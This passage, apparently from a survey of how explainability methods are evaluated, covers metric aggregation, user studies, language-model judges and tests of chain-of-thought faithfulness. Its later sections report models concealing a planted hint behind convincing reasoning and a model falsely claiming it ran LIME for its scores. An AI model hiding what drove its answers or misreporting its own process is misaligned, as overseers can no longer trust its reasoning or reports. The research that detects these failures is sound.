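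Changing the weights of these three metrics can reverse the order of two tools. LATEC doesn't merge the qualities into one score, but its published ranks for images show what would happen if it did. LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) passes the model's output back through the network and divides it among the pixels. The table gives rounded mean ranks, from 1 (best) to 17 (worst).

| | Faithfulness (11 metrics) | Robustness (6) | Complexity (3) | Mean of the three qualities | Mean of all 20 metrics |
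|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 6 | 4 | 17 | 9 | **7** |
| LRP | 12 | 11 | 1 | **8** | 10 |

LRP ranks above Expected Gradients if each quality counts equally, although it does much worse on faithfulness and robustness. If each metric counts equally, Expected Gradients ranks higher, but only because LATEC includes more faithfulness metrics than complexity metrics. DeepLIFT SHAP does better than both with either set of weights. Neither set is based on what users need. Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice for its faithfulness and robustness, which seems sensible given their doubts about the complexity metrics.

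### Counting one view several times

In an average, two metrics that always give the same scores count as one metric with double weight. Adding one copy of the first metric to the comparison of A and B makes both averages 0.70, and adding a second copy makes A win by 0.725 to 0.70. Near-duplicates are common. Dembinsky and colleagues found more than 400 metrics in the literature, many of which differed only in details such as their settings.

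LATEC contains an extreme case. On the 3D scans, three of its 11 faithfulness metrics gave all 17 tools exactly the same ranks, although the same three metrics differed on images. The ranks largely follow the order in which the benchmark lists its tools, so they may come from tied scores instead of real differences. Whatever the cause, one ranking contributes three of the 11 ranks in each tool's mean. Counting it once reverses the order of these three tools:

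| Tool | Mean rank, all 11 metrics | Mean rank, identical ranking counted once |
|---|---|---|
| LRP Attention | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| Expected Gradients | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| DeepLIFT | 7.2 | 5.9 |

Correlations between metrics can reveal near-duplicates before they distort an average. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) tested 13 tools with 17 metrics on eight datasets and four models that read documents such as forms and receipts. They then correlated the rankings from different metrics.

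| Metrics | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimation, sufficiency, AOPC and a relative of AOPC | Strong |
| Sensitivity-N with other faithfulness metrics | Moderate, about 0.5 to 0.65 |
| Monotonicity correlation | Weak, and only with faithfulness estimation |
| Infidelity and monotonicity | None with the other faithfulness metrics |
| Three complexity metrics that use only the explanation | Moderate, about 0.54 to 0.66 |
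| Effective complexity, which alters the input | Very weak with two of those three, none with the other |

They also ran faithfulness correlation and Sensitivity-N with 20%, 40% and 60% of the features altered. The rankings hardly changed, so a single setting may be enough. Reporting all three as separate metrics would triple the weight of each test.

A strong correlation between two metrics doesn't always mean that an evaluator should drop one. Sufficiency and AOPC alter the input in opposite ways, so by Campbell and Fiske's standard, agreement between them is more reassuring than agreement between two versions of AOPC. An evaluator can group metrics that use the same procedure, average the scores within each group, and then average the group scores, but still has to decide what counts as the same procedure.

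A metric that doesn't correlate with the others may be measuring something they miss, or it may not work. Saifullah and colleagues examined the raw scores to find out. Monotonicity gives only 0 or 1, and it was nearly always 0 because a little noise is enough to fail an explanation. Infidelity, in the version that adds random noise to the input, was almost the same for every tool except two based on attention. Saifullah and colleagues judged both metrics unreliable for their documents. Ranking the tools hides this problem, because 13 nearly identical scores still become ranks from 1 to 13.

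Whether metrics are redundant also depends on how they are implemented. Effective complexity closely matched the other complexity metrics in LATEC, where it counted attributions above a threshold, but not in *DocXEval*, where it measured the model's response to altered inputs. An evaluator can't rely on a published list of redundant metrics without checking that it is based on the same formulas they are using.

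### Correlations that change when datasets are pooled

Two metrics can agree about which tool is better on every dataset and still have a negative correlation overall. Here is a small example:

| | Metric X | Metric Y |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1, tool P | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Dataset 1, tool Q | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Dataset 2, tool P | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Dataset 2, tool Q | 0.8 | 0.3 |

P ranks above Q on both metrics in each dataset, but the rank correlation between the metrics across all four rows is −0.6. This pooled correlation mostly reflects the difference between the datasets, since scores on the second dataset are higher for metric X and lower for metric Y. A user choosing between P and Q for one model and one dataset needs the correlation within each dataset.

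Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found large differences of this kind in real data. Their metric converts an explanation into a formula that predicts the model's output and measures the formula's accuracy on new cases. They applied it to SHAP, LIME and two methods that plot each feature's average effect, using 13 datasets and four types of model. They correlated it with five established metrics, first over all the results and then within each of 1,040 comparisons in which the four methods explained the same model trained on the same data.

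| Metric | Correlation over all results | Average correlation within comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | 0.120 | 0.433 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.628 | 0.452 |
| Max-sensitivity (robustness) | −0.237 | 0.035 |
| Complexity | −0.090 | 0.003 |
| Sparseness | 0.190 | 0.012 |

Within comparisons, infidelity and faithfulness correlation are about equally related to an evaluator's metric. From the pooled figures, however, the evaluator might conclude that infidelity measures something quite different from their metric and that faithfulness correlation nearly duplicates it. Infidelity is a squared error, so it probably depends on how widely a model's outputs vary, which differs between datasets and is unrelated to the choice of tool.

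The within-comparison figures are still uncertain because each correlation involves only four explanation methods. The 1,040 comparisons also reuse the same 13 datasets, so they provide less evidence than 1,040 independent comparisons would. *DocXEval* reduces the pooling problem by using rankings instead of raw scores.

Selbæk and Hammer also give a reason to keep complexity out of a combined faithfulness score. They damaged explanations by adding noise or by shuffling the effects among a feature's values, and counted how often each metric gave the undamaged version a better score. Faithfulness correlation did so 98% of the time, but sparseness only 35% and complexity only 32%. Noise tends to exaggerate a few features, which concentrates the explanation and improves both scores. Neither metric is meant to measure faithfulness, but an average that includes them can rise when an explanation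 gets worse.

Infidelity did well when the alternative was noisy, but it gave the undamaged version a better score than a shuffled one only 35% of the time. These results and its moderate correlation within comparisons suggest that infidelity is somewhat informative on tables, but in *DocXEval* it could barely distinguish the tools. Evaluators therefore have to decide separately for each kind of data whether and how to include it in a combined score.

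### When to withhold a combined score

A combined score makes most sense when the metrics measure the same quality, have each passed tests with worthless or damaged explanations, and use different enough procedures that their errors might cancel out. If they measure different qualities, the evaluator needs to justify how much a gain in one makes up for a loss in another. Without that justification, reporting the scores separately is more honest. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026), a proposed template for documenting metrics, asks authors whose metrics diverge to state which property takes priority and why.

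Once the scores exist, the evaluator can also easily test whether the winner is stable by removing each losing tool in turn, then each metric, and recalculating with both fixed bounds and ranks. If the winner changes, the evaluator should publish the separate scores and say what changed it. The evaluator should choose the rule for combining the scores before seeing the results, because choosing it afterwards would let someone pick the winner.

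Some differences between tools are too small to rank. Saifullah and colleagues used the Friedman test, which checks whether a group of tools differ at all, then compared the tools in pairs, correcting for the number of comparisons. On completeness, KernelSHAP had a better mean rank than Integrated Gradients, but the difference was not statistically significant. On sparseness, the vast majority of tools did not differ significantly, even though their mean ranks were far apart. Tools without a significant difference should share a place in the ranking. This doesn't prove that they are equally good, because a study with more datasets might find a difference.

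For a lender choosing a tool for refusal notices, applying the metrics one after another may be easier to defend than averaging them. The lender could keep only the tools whose notices score clearly higher than shuffled ones on comprehensiveness, measured against applicants who just passed. It could then choose the remaining tool whose stated reasons change least between repeated runs. The lender would have to justify the minimum score and the decision to put faithfulness first, but not how much faithfulness to give up for more stability. Adding a poor tool to the comparison would not change the choice.

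## Adding evidence from people and AI judges

Metrics can show that a refusal notice describes the lender's model correctly, but not that an applicant will understand the notice or act sensibly on it. Evaluators test that by giving explanations to people. Their studies measure three things.

| What the study measures | Typical task | What good results are evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Rate the explanation for clarity, trust or satisfaction | People will accept the explanation |
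| Prediction | Work out what the model will output for a new case | People understand the model, and the explanation is at least partly faithful |
| Decisions | Do a task with the model's help | The explanation is useful for that task |

People liking an explanation isn't evidence that it is faithful, because they can like one that has nothing to do with the model. If people predict a model's behavior better with its explanations than without them, the explanations probably contain correct information about the model. If they don't, the explanations may be wrong, or correct but hard to use. Better decisions don't establish faithfulness, because an explanation that teaches someone about the task can help even if the model reached its answer another way.

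### Faithfulness and prediction

Most comparisons of metrics with human performance use real tools, whose explanations differ in appearance as well as faithfulness. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by inventing the data and the model. Each of the 200 participants saw 40 jagged lines and predicted whether an AI would label each one A or B. The label depended on one short stretch of the line, where a peak had been added for A or a valley for B. A heatmap marked that stretch, either exactly or slightly off target. Participants learned the AI's label after each of the first 20 lines but not after the last 20, which were the test.

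Participants averaged 69% correct when the heatmap was exact, 62.5% when it overlapped the right stretch by 85%, 54% at 70% overlap and 52.5% at 55% overlap. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell as the heatmap became less faithful, but not in proportion to the score. The drop from 70% to 55% overlap made almost no difference, and the study was too small to settle whether 85% is worse than 100%. At 70% overlap, the heatmap was only nine points out of place on a line of 200 points, yet no participant got more than 75% right. Average accuracy at that overlap was close to guessing, but an evaluator who saw a score of 0.7 might think the explanation had kept most of its value.

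Only 23 of the 51 people who saw exact heatmaps got at least 80% of their predictions right. When asked what rule the AI used, 11 of those 23 described the wrong one or none, so accurate prediction is also imperfect evidence of understanding.

The experiment had no group without explanations, and the errors real tools make are messier than a shifted heatmap. Baer and colleagues review three earlier studies that used real image tools and found no consistent match between metrics and human performance. In at least one of these studies, participants could apparently do the task by recognising the picture, whatever the heatmap showed.

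### Metrics and ratings

The link between metrics and how much people like an explanation is weaker still. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), Liedeker, Ell and colleagues asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactual explanations of predictions about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. They compared the average ratings with seven metrics, such as the number of features changed. Over all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined rating (0.307). The trust score measures how much closer the altered case is to its new class than to any other. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in size.

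Pooling the datasets hid some stronger relationships. The diversity metric, which measures how unrelated the changed features are, correlated negatively with several ratings for mushrooms and positively for obesity. (Participants answered from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the paper doesn't mention reversing the scale, so it is unclear which sign means that people liked the explanation more.)

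Liedeker and colleagues also tried to predict people's ratings from all 127 combinations of the metrics, but even their best type of model did worse on average than guessing the mean rating. They had at most 30 explanations per dataset, which is too few to detect a modest relationship, but a metric that could stand in for people's ratings should have shown a strong one.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap among people doing more realistic work. In the study, 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews with either one of eight versions of SHAP or no explanation. The versions differed in how they filled in missing features, while the screen layout stayed the same. The version with a baseline of zero scored best on a deletion metric for faithfulness, but analysts rated it among the most confusing.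 None of the standard metrics was positively associated with clarity or confidence.

These results don't show that the metrics fail to measure faithfulness, because a correct explanation can be confusing, especially when the model itself behaves in a confusing way.

### Six scales that measure about two things

User studies often report ratings on several scales, which can look like several pieces of evidence. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to compare two explanations of why an AI had classed a product review as real or fake. One was a short text by ChatGPT and the other highlighted words in the review. People preferred the text on all six scales: understandability, satisfaction, trust, decision support, persuasiveness and mental effort.

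The researchers then checked whether the scales measured different things. By one common standard, a scale is distinct if it is more strongly related to its own questions than to any other scale. Satisfaction scored 0.87 for its own questions but correlated at 0.99 with understandability. Trust and decision support correlated at 0.96. Only mental effort correlated weakly with the other scales, at 0.21 to 0.35.

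The five overlapping scales had an average correlation of about 0.93. By the formula used earlier for averaging tools, they carry about as much separate information as 1.06 unrelated scales. The six results therefore amount to roughly two findings, that people preferred the text and that they found it less demanding. A combined score that included all six would count the general preference five times.

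The overlap doesn't prove that trust and understanding are the same. People who strongly prefer one explanation may favour it on every question, much as the schoolchildren in the 1934 study rated courteous classmates as honest. An evaluator could separate the two by using different methods, testing understanding through prediction and trust by whether people follow the AI when it is wrong.

Other questionnaires have the same problem. In Liedeker and colleagues' study, one underlying factor accounted for 74% of the variation in five ratings. Baer and colleagues' five ratings correlated with one another at 0.65 to 0.83, but with prediction accuracy at no more than 0.24. Some ratings are more closely related to accuracy than others. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people who rated the explanations higher on explanatory power made somewhat smaller errors (correlation −0.32), while satisfaction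 with the AI was almost unrelated to error (−0.07).

Naveed and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, and the preference can't substitute for that measurement because of how they wrote their prompts. They wrote one prompt to match how people judge reviews, not to reproduce the classifier's reasoning, and in a second prompt they asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation".

### Confidence and decisions

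Studies of decisions can compare how sure people feel with how often they are right. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), Cohen, Feng and colleagues asked 27 students to solve picture puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a grid. The students answered alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, either a heatmap or written reasons.

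| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved accuracy without raising confidence. The explanation raised confidence without improving accuracy.

Cohen and colleagues ran two further experiments, one with picture puzzles and the other with logic questions from a law school admission test. Different students got different kinds of help, and the AI was wrong on four of every ten questions. The researchers counted how often students recovered from an AI error, meaning that they rejected the AI's answer and found the right one.

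| Help given with the AI's answer | Errors recovered, picture puzzles | Errors recovered, logic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation written by a language model | 16.2% | 47.5% |
| Probability of each possible answer | 37.5% | 35.0% |

The gap on the picture puzzles is weak evidence that probabilities protect people from errors better than explanations do, even though it looks large. The difference across all four kinds of AI help narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Each condition had only 20 students, so the percentages represent about 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80. Some of the gap may also be due to the different models used, because the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from DCNet, a network trained on these puzzles.

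The order was reversed on the logic questions. Students with explanations also answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 47% for those with probabilities and 60% for the AI alone. (The paper reports identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, which is probably a copying error. The accuracy result is safer because separate pairwise tests support it.) One likely reason the explanations helped is that readers can check a written argument against a written question. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%. These results don't show that the explanations were faithful, because a sound argument helps the reader whether or not the model used it.

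Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found no reliable gain in accuracy from any of the eight versions of SHAP, but three versions raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half. They warn of automation bias, which is excessive reliance on a machine. Their results are consistent with this bias, though higher confidence alone doesn't show that analysts followed more of the model's mistakes. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), by contrast, explanations made no significant difference to confidence, but the AI's stated certainty did.

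### Language models as judges

User studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers have language models rate explanations instead. In *XAI-Arena* (2026), Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate explanations from SHAP, LIME and three other tools on eight qualities, such as clarity, actionability and faithfulness. The model played four roles, including a data scientist and a user with no technical background, and produced 17,252 sets of ratings.

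To check these ratings, the researchers asked 48 people to rate explanations of two models' predictions about whether one telephone customer would leave. The average human and AI ratings had a rank correlation of 0.693 across 32 pairs of averages (eight qualities for each of four written explanations).

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it pools ratings of different qualities. GPT-5.4 gave the main set of explanations an average of 5.70 out of 7 for clarity and 2.89 for actionability. If people also find explanations clearer than they are actionable, the ratings will correlate even if the AI can't tell a good explanation from a bad one. Separate correlations for each quality would test this, but each uses only four explanations, and they range from 1.0 for simplicity to −0.89 for actionability. The correlation for faithfulness was 0.8, but random rankings of four items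 would produce a correlation of 0.8 or higher one time in six.

Even perfect agreement between AI judges and human raters on faithfulness would mean little, because neither could see how the model worked. Suppose two lending models both refuse an applicant, one because of debt and the other because of income. A judge who sees only the applicant's details, the refusal and a notice giving debt as the reason has the same information in both cases. The judge therefore has no basis for rating the notice differently, even though it is faithful to only one of the models. This limit applies to both people and AI, however capable they are.

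Such a judge can still detect some faults, such as attributions that don't add up to the stated change in the output. It can also use general knowledge about the tools. GPT-5.4 may have done this, because the prompt named the tool and the type of model. The choice of tool accounted for about 87% of the variation in its faithfulness ratings. For SHAP and LIME, the ratings barely correlated with a metric based on removing the top-ranked features (−0.13), but correlated strongly with the stability of the rankings (0.75). Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues note that the second correlation may partly reflect SHAP's higher scores on both stability and rated faithfulness. They present the AI ratings as a supplement to human studies.

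An evaluator can test a judge by swapping the names of the tools or shuffling the attributions among the features. If the ratings follow the names, or don't fall after shuffling, the judge isn't detecting faithfulness. A judge that passes might still be rewarding plausibility, so the evaluator should also test it on explanations of a model built to make its predictions for a known but surprising reason.

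Some automated judges are designed to predict people's preferences. Franchi's *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* introduces a score that predicts which image explanations people will prefer. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024), seven language models stood in for the participants in a user study and reproduced most of its conclusions, though some matched people better than others.

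Language models can provide better evidence of faithfulness by predicting the explained model's outputs from its explanations. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) collected the accuracy of such predictions alongside ratings. The evaluator can check each prediction against the model's actual output, but also needs to know how well the judge predicts without explanations, because it may predict well from general knowledge alone.

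### When people and metrics conflict

The evaluator should decide whether the dispute is about faithfulness or usefulness, because different evidence takes priority for each. A metric that has passed its own tests outweighs ratings from people or AI judges on faithfulness, but measurements of people's decisions outweigh both metrics and ratings on usefulness.

| Faithfulness metrics | People | Response |
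|---|---|---|
| Good | Dislike the explanation | Keep the content and improve the presentation |
| Good | Can't predict the model | Try a simpler presentation, and check whether the metric misses errors that matter |
| Poor | Like the explanation or feel more confident | Reject it as an account of the model |
| Poor | Predict the model better than without it | Retest the metric on a planted model, because it may be wrong |
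| Poor | Make better decisions | Offer it as help with the task, not as an account of the model |

A lender should therefore drop a refusal notice that fails on faithfulness, even if applicants find it clear and fair. The lender can then test the remaining versions by asking people which changes to an application would most improve its score, then checking their answers by running the model.

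## Cross-checking a language model's stated reasoning

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers. Like any explanation, this chain of thought can be unfaithful, meaning that it may not show how the model reached its answer. The model still has the question as input when it writes the answer, so it may make little use of the reasoning. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) gives the example of a model asked whether the product of the two smallest primes is greater than their sum. The written steps put the product at 6 and the sum at 23, then conclude "6 > 5, so yes". The answer is right, but it doesn't follow from the written sum.

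Stated reasoning can also be unfaithful by leaving out something that influenced the answer. A test of whether the model used its stated reasoning can easily miss such an omission, so evaluators need more than one kind of test.

### Four kinds of test

Editing tests change the written reasoning and record what happens to the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives an example in which someone has 5 apples and buys 3 more. The evaluator changes the 3 to 7 and the total to 12 in the model's reasoning, then lets the model continue. If it answers 12, it is relying on the written step. If it answers 8 without comment, it is ignoring the step. It may also note that the number in the question is 3 and correct the total. A score based only on the final answer counts this correction as a failure, even though the step clearly affected the model's output. Other tests cut the reasoning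 short, replace it with dots, or reword it. Rewording should leave the answer unchanged.

The evaluator plants a hint by adding a remark such as "A Stanford professor guessed B" and keeps the cases where the answer switches to B. The reasoning passes if it mentions the hint. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) describes a failure in which Llama-3.1-8B answered E to a maths problem but, when given a hint towards B, wrote a convincing derivation of B that never mentioned the hint.

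In an unlearning test, the evaluator splits the reasoning into steps and, for each step, trains a copy of the model to make that step's content words unlikely while keeping its other predictions stable. If the copy gives a different answer, the original probably relied on the knowledge in that step. The test suits factual questions better than arithmetic, because suppressing a number or a plus sign can disrupt unrelated calculations.

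Information-flow tests check whether the answer depends on the question directly or through the reasoning, for example by preventing the model from reading either the question or the reasoning when it answers.

| Test | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake or cut changes the answer | The answer depends on the text, which may still omit something | The model can answer without that text, or it corrected the mistake |
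| Rewording leaves the answer unchanged | The exact wording doesn't matter (perhaps because the model ignores the text) | The answer depends on wording as well as meaning |
| The reasoning mentions a hint | The model disclosed this influence, but perhaps not others | The reasoning omits something that changed the answer |
| Unlearning a step changes the answer | The model relied on that knowledge, unless the training damaged something else | The model has another route to the answer, or the unlearning didn't work |
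| Information passes through the reasoning | The answer depends on the reasoning more than on the question directly | The model may be taking a shortcut from the question |

Researchers disagree about what a failed hint test means. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that it means the chain of thought is incomplete, because a short text can't include everything that affects a model's computation. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test passed other faithfulness tests. The models also mentioned hints much more often with a larger reasoning budget. These results are a good reason not to call the whole chain false, but someone auditing a model for hidden influences still needs to know that the chain left out the hint.

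Deciding whether a chain of thought mentions a hint also requires judgement. Young applied three detection methods to 10,276 chains in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) and argues against treating a single faithfulness percentage as a fixed property of a model.

### How often the tests are right

Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, designed tasks in which the model's output reveals which intermediate calculations it must have made, so they could label 3,066 reasoning chains from ten models as faithful or unfaithful. They scored each faithfulness test by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random faithful chain above a random unfaithful one. Most tests scored close to 0.50, the score for guessing. The best test on whole chains reached 0.70, and a different test did best on individual steps, with 0.59.

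A test can even score rationalisations as more faithful than faithful chains. Angdembay and colleagues compared a step-removal test with human labels on 633 chains and found an AUROC of 0.35. When the answer was correct, removing a step changed its probability by 0.23 on average for chains labelled faithful and by 0.41 for those labelled as rationalisations. They suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again. Annotators can't see the model's computation, so their labels are not ground truth, but the possibility that a model can recover missing steps is a good reason not to treat a failed editing test as proof of unfaithfulness.

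In the same data, 69% of the chains labelled unfaithful led to wrong answers. Among wrong answers, no algorithmic test was detectably better than chance. A language-model judge did better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on correct answers and 0.68 on wrong ones. However, the judge and the annotators both read the text, so their agreement may partly reflect what looks plausible to both.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model cannot perform well without it. Faithfulness results on easy questions may therefore be weak evidence about hard ones.

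### Training on one test and scoring with the others

Sun, Wang and colleagues introduced FaithMATE in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026). FaithMATE trains a model to do well on one faithfulness metric and checks whether its scores on others improve. The paper calls a metric contextual if it works with the input or the written reasoning, and parametric if it changes the model's parameters.

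| Metric | What it does | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | Cuts off a third of the reasoning | 0.04 seconds |
| Filler Token | Replaces the reasoning with dots | 0.04 seconds |
| Adding Mistake | Replaces a word with its opposite and lets the model continue | 3.9 seconds |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the first part and lets the model continue | 5.4 seconds |
| CC-SHAP | Checks whether the same input words influence the reasoning and the answer | 5 minutes |
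| Unlearning (parametric) | Measures the share of steps whose removal from the model changes the answer | 20 minutes |

The procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes 40 chains for each question.
2. One metric scores them, and the researchers keep the best and the worst.
3. They train the model either to imitate the best chain (supervised fine-tuning) or to prefer it to the worst (direct preference optimization).
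4. The trained model writes new chains, and all six metrics score them.

They did this for every metric except CC-SHAP, which was too slow to train on, using three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Preference training raised the target metric in 29 of 30 cases and imitation in 26 of 30. The other metrics often improved too:

| Trained on | Scored with | Comparisons that improved |
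|---|---|---|
| One of the four editing metrics | The other three | 96 of 144 (67%) |
| One of the four editing metrics | Unlearning | 40 of 48 (83%) |
| Unlearning | The five contextual metrics | 47 of 55 (85%) |

The editing metrics are related but not interchangeable. If training on one metric had no real effect on the others, about half of the comparisons would improve by chance. Training on Adding Mistake lowered the Paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. A model can do better on Adding Mistake by becoming sensitive to any change in the text, including a harmless rewording. When Sun and colleagues merged pairs of Llama models trained on different editing metrics, all six merged models did worse than the original model on Paraphrasing but better on the other three metrics.

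Sun and colleagues conclude that unlearning is the more reliable training target, but the counts don't clearly support this. The count of 47 out of 55 leaves out one training run, in which four of the five contextual scores fell. Including it gives 48 out of 60, or 80%, slightly below the 83% in the other direction. The size of the gains is better evidence. Training on an editing metric improved unlearning scores about 21% to 83% as much as training on unlearning itself did, depending on the metric and the questions.

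Training a model on one metric and checking whether a second also improves is a stricter test of their agreement than correlation. Two metrics can correlate because both give high scores on questions where the model is unsure and any disturbance changes its answer. Training on one metric encourages whatever raises its score, including tricks that work only on that metric. If the second metric also improves, the two have more in common than a coincidental correlation on the original reasoning chains. If it doesn't, at least one metric is sensitive to something the other isn't, but the result doesn't show which is better.

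Even when both metrics improve, they may share an error. The editing metrics measure how far the probability of the original answer falls, so a more confident model can show a larger drop on several of them at once. Accuracy rose in every training run on one of the two question sets, so greater confidence may explain some of the shared gains.

### Measuring the route from question to answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, set three requirements for a reasoning chain C between a question P and an answer A. The chain should be sufficient, meaning it leaves little uncertainty about the answer (low H(A | C)). It should be complete, meaning the question adds almost no information about the answer once the chain is known (I(P; A | C) ≈ 0). It should also be necessary, meaning that changing it changes the answer. These requirements resemble sufficiency and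 comprehensiveness for rationales, with the chain in place of the selected features.

One way to measure completeness and necessity is to prevent the model from using part of the text when it produces its answer. Suppose two language models each give a 90% probability of refusing a loan.

| What the model can read when it answers | Model that uses its reasoning | Model that takes a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
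| Application and reasoning | 90% | 90% |
| Reasoning only | 90% | 50% |
| Application only | 50% | 90% |

Jia and colleagues measure each change by the KL divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the original probability of each answer and q is its probability after blocking. A change from 90% to 50% gives 0.37, and no change gives 0. The first model scores 0 after blocking the application and 0.37 after blocking its reasoning. The second model's scores are the reverse.

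They also used gradients to divide the answer's sensitivity among the parts of the text, with one metric for the question's share and another for the reasoning's share.

Jia and colleagues checked their metrics on two models whose order of faithfulness they already knew. They gave Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B science questions with hints and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. According to four language-model judges, Qwen acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek 54.3%, so Qwen should score as more faithful. The entropy and gradient metrics also scored Qwen higher. The blocking metric for necessity clearly separated the models but put them in the wrong order. One possible reason is that a model can use its reasoning and still be able to answer from the question alone, especially when the question contains a hint.

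The blocking metric for completeness had a different fault. On a model trained to repair code, it varied with how certain the model was of its answer, so it did not measure shortcuts alone.

The metrics that ordered the two models correctly passed only a weak check, because a metric that ordered them at random would be right half the time. The known order also came from a hint test, so the check shows agreement with that test rather than with independent ground truth. The two gradient metrics are not separate successes, because the shares of the question, the reasoning and the answer add up to 1. If the answer's share stays the same, one metric rises when the other falls.

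Jia and colleagues also changed training to rely more on the model's reasoning. On maths problems, a model trained this way followed wrong hints about as often as an ordinarily trained one, but mentioned them more often. A model can therefore disclose a shortcut more often without using it less.

### Removing the concepts that two answers share

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tested the internal concepts behind a model's answers. They had the model answer each question directly and again after reasoning, and kept the cases where the answers matched. They used a sparse autoencoder to list the concepts active just before each answer. In the direct run, they then removed the concepts that appeared on both lists and measured how far the answer's probability fell. The written reasoning doesn't always name these internal concepts.

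Across five models and four datasets, the amount of overlap barely predicted the effect of removal. A case with above-median overlap had a 54% chance of an above-median effect, compared with 50% for any case. Overlap alone is therefore poor evidence that the shared concepts matter. Removing the shared concepts, however, lowered the probability much more than removing the same number of other active concepts, so the effect was not just a result of disturbing the model.

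Even a large effect doesn't show that the model used its written reasoning. A model that settles on an answer at once and then writes a justification could have the same important concepts active during both steps, and so score well on this test. In a small comparison on one model, scores correlated at only about 0.10 with editing metrics and 0.25 with unlearning. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their test adds something new. They may be right, but a faulty metric would also correlate weakly with the others.

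### Checking a model's account with other tools

Researchers can also test a model's account of itself against explanation tools. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) asked three language models whether pairs of database records described the same thing, such as a camera listed by two shops. Each model also scored the importance of every field and proposed a change that would reverse its answer. The researchers compared these accounts with the output of three tools: LEMON (attributions), MINUN (counterfactuals) and CERTA (both).

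| Check, for whole fields | Models' own accounts | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy measure after removing top-ranked fields (lower is better) | 0.15 to 0.32 | Below 0.1 |
| Proposed changes that reversed the answer | 63% to 81% | 82% to 100% |

The comparison favours the tools because they find explanations by altering records and rerunning the model, much as the metrics do. The models' failures are more informative, because they show that the models were often wrong about what would change their own decisions. Between 19% and 37% of the changes the models proposed left the answer the same.

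Prompting the same model in different ways also produced inconsistent explanations. Kendall's τ between field rankings from different prompts was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-8B, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. The share of importance that a model assigned to the fields it proposed changing ranged from 6% to 78%, depending on the model and prompt. The paper's text and figure are inconsistent about which model did best. When Teofili and colleagues asked how the models had calculated the scores, ChatGPT-5's usual answer was that it had run LIME, but it sometimes described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders".

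These accounts can still suggest which features to test. Ellmer, a hybrid method from Teofili and colleagues, collects the features a model names under several prompts and has a tool test only those. It nearly matched the full tools while processing 10 to 100 times less text.

### Which tests to combine

| Way of being unfaithful | Useful combination | What would mostly repeat a test |
|---|---|---|
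| The model doesn't use its written reasoning | Adding Mistake with Paraphrasing, to separate attention to meaning from sensitivity to any edit | Early Answering with Filler Token, since both remove text |
| The reasoning omits an influence | A planted hint, with a gradient metric to look for shortcuts nobody planted | The two gradient metrics together |
| The model doesn't rely on the knowledge it states | Unlearning, with an editing test to check whether the text matters too | Two ways of scoring the same unlearned copies |
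| The account names the wrong inputs | The model's proposed change, tested by rerunning the model | Asking the model again with a new prompt |

Suppose a lender's language model writes reasons for refusing a loan. The lender can test whether debt affected the decision by changing the stated debt in the application and rerunning the model. It can test whether the model used what it wrote by changing the debt only in the written reasoning. Neither test would reveal that the applicant's postcode also mattered. To test that, the lender could change the postcode and, if the decision changes, check whether the reasoning mentions the postcode.

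## Cross-checking tools that read a language model's internals

Changing an applicant's postcode and rerunning the model can show that the postcode affected the decision, but only if the lender thinks to test it. Tools that read the model's internals can suggest what to test. They work on activations, the lists of numbers that a language model computes at each layer for each token (a word or part of a word).

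### Presence and use

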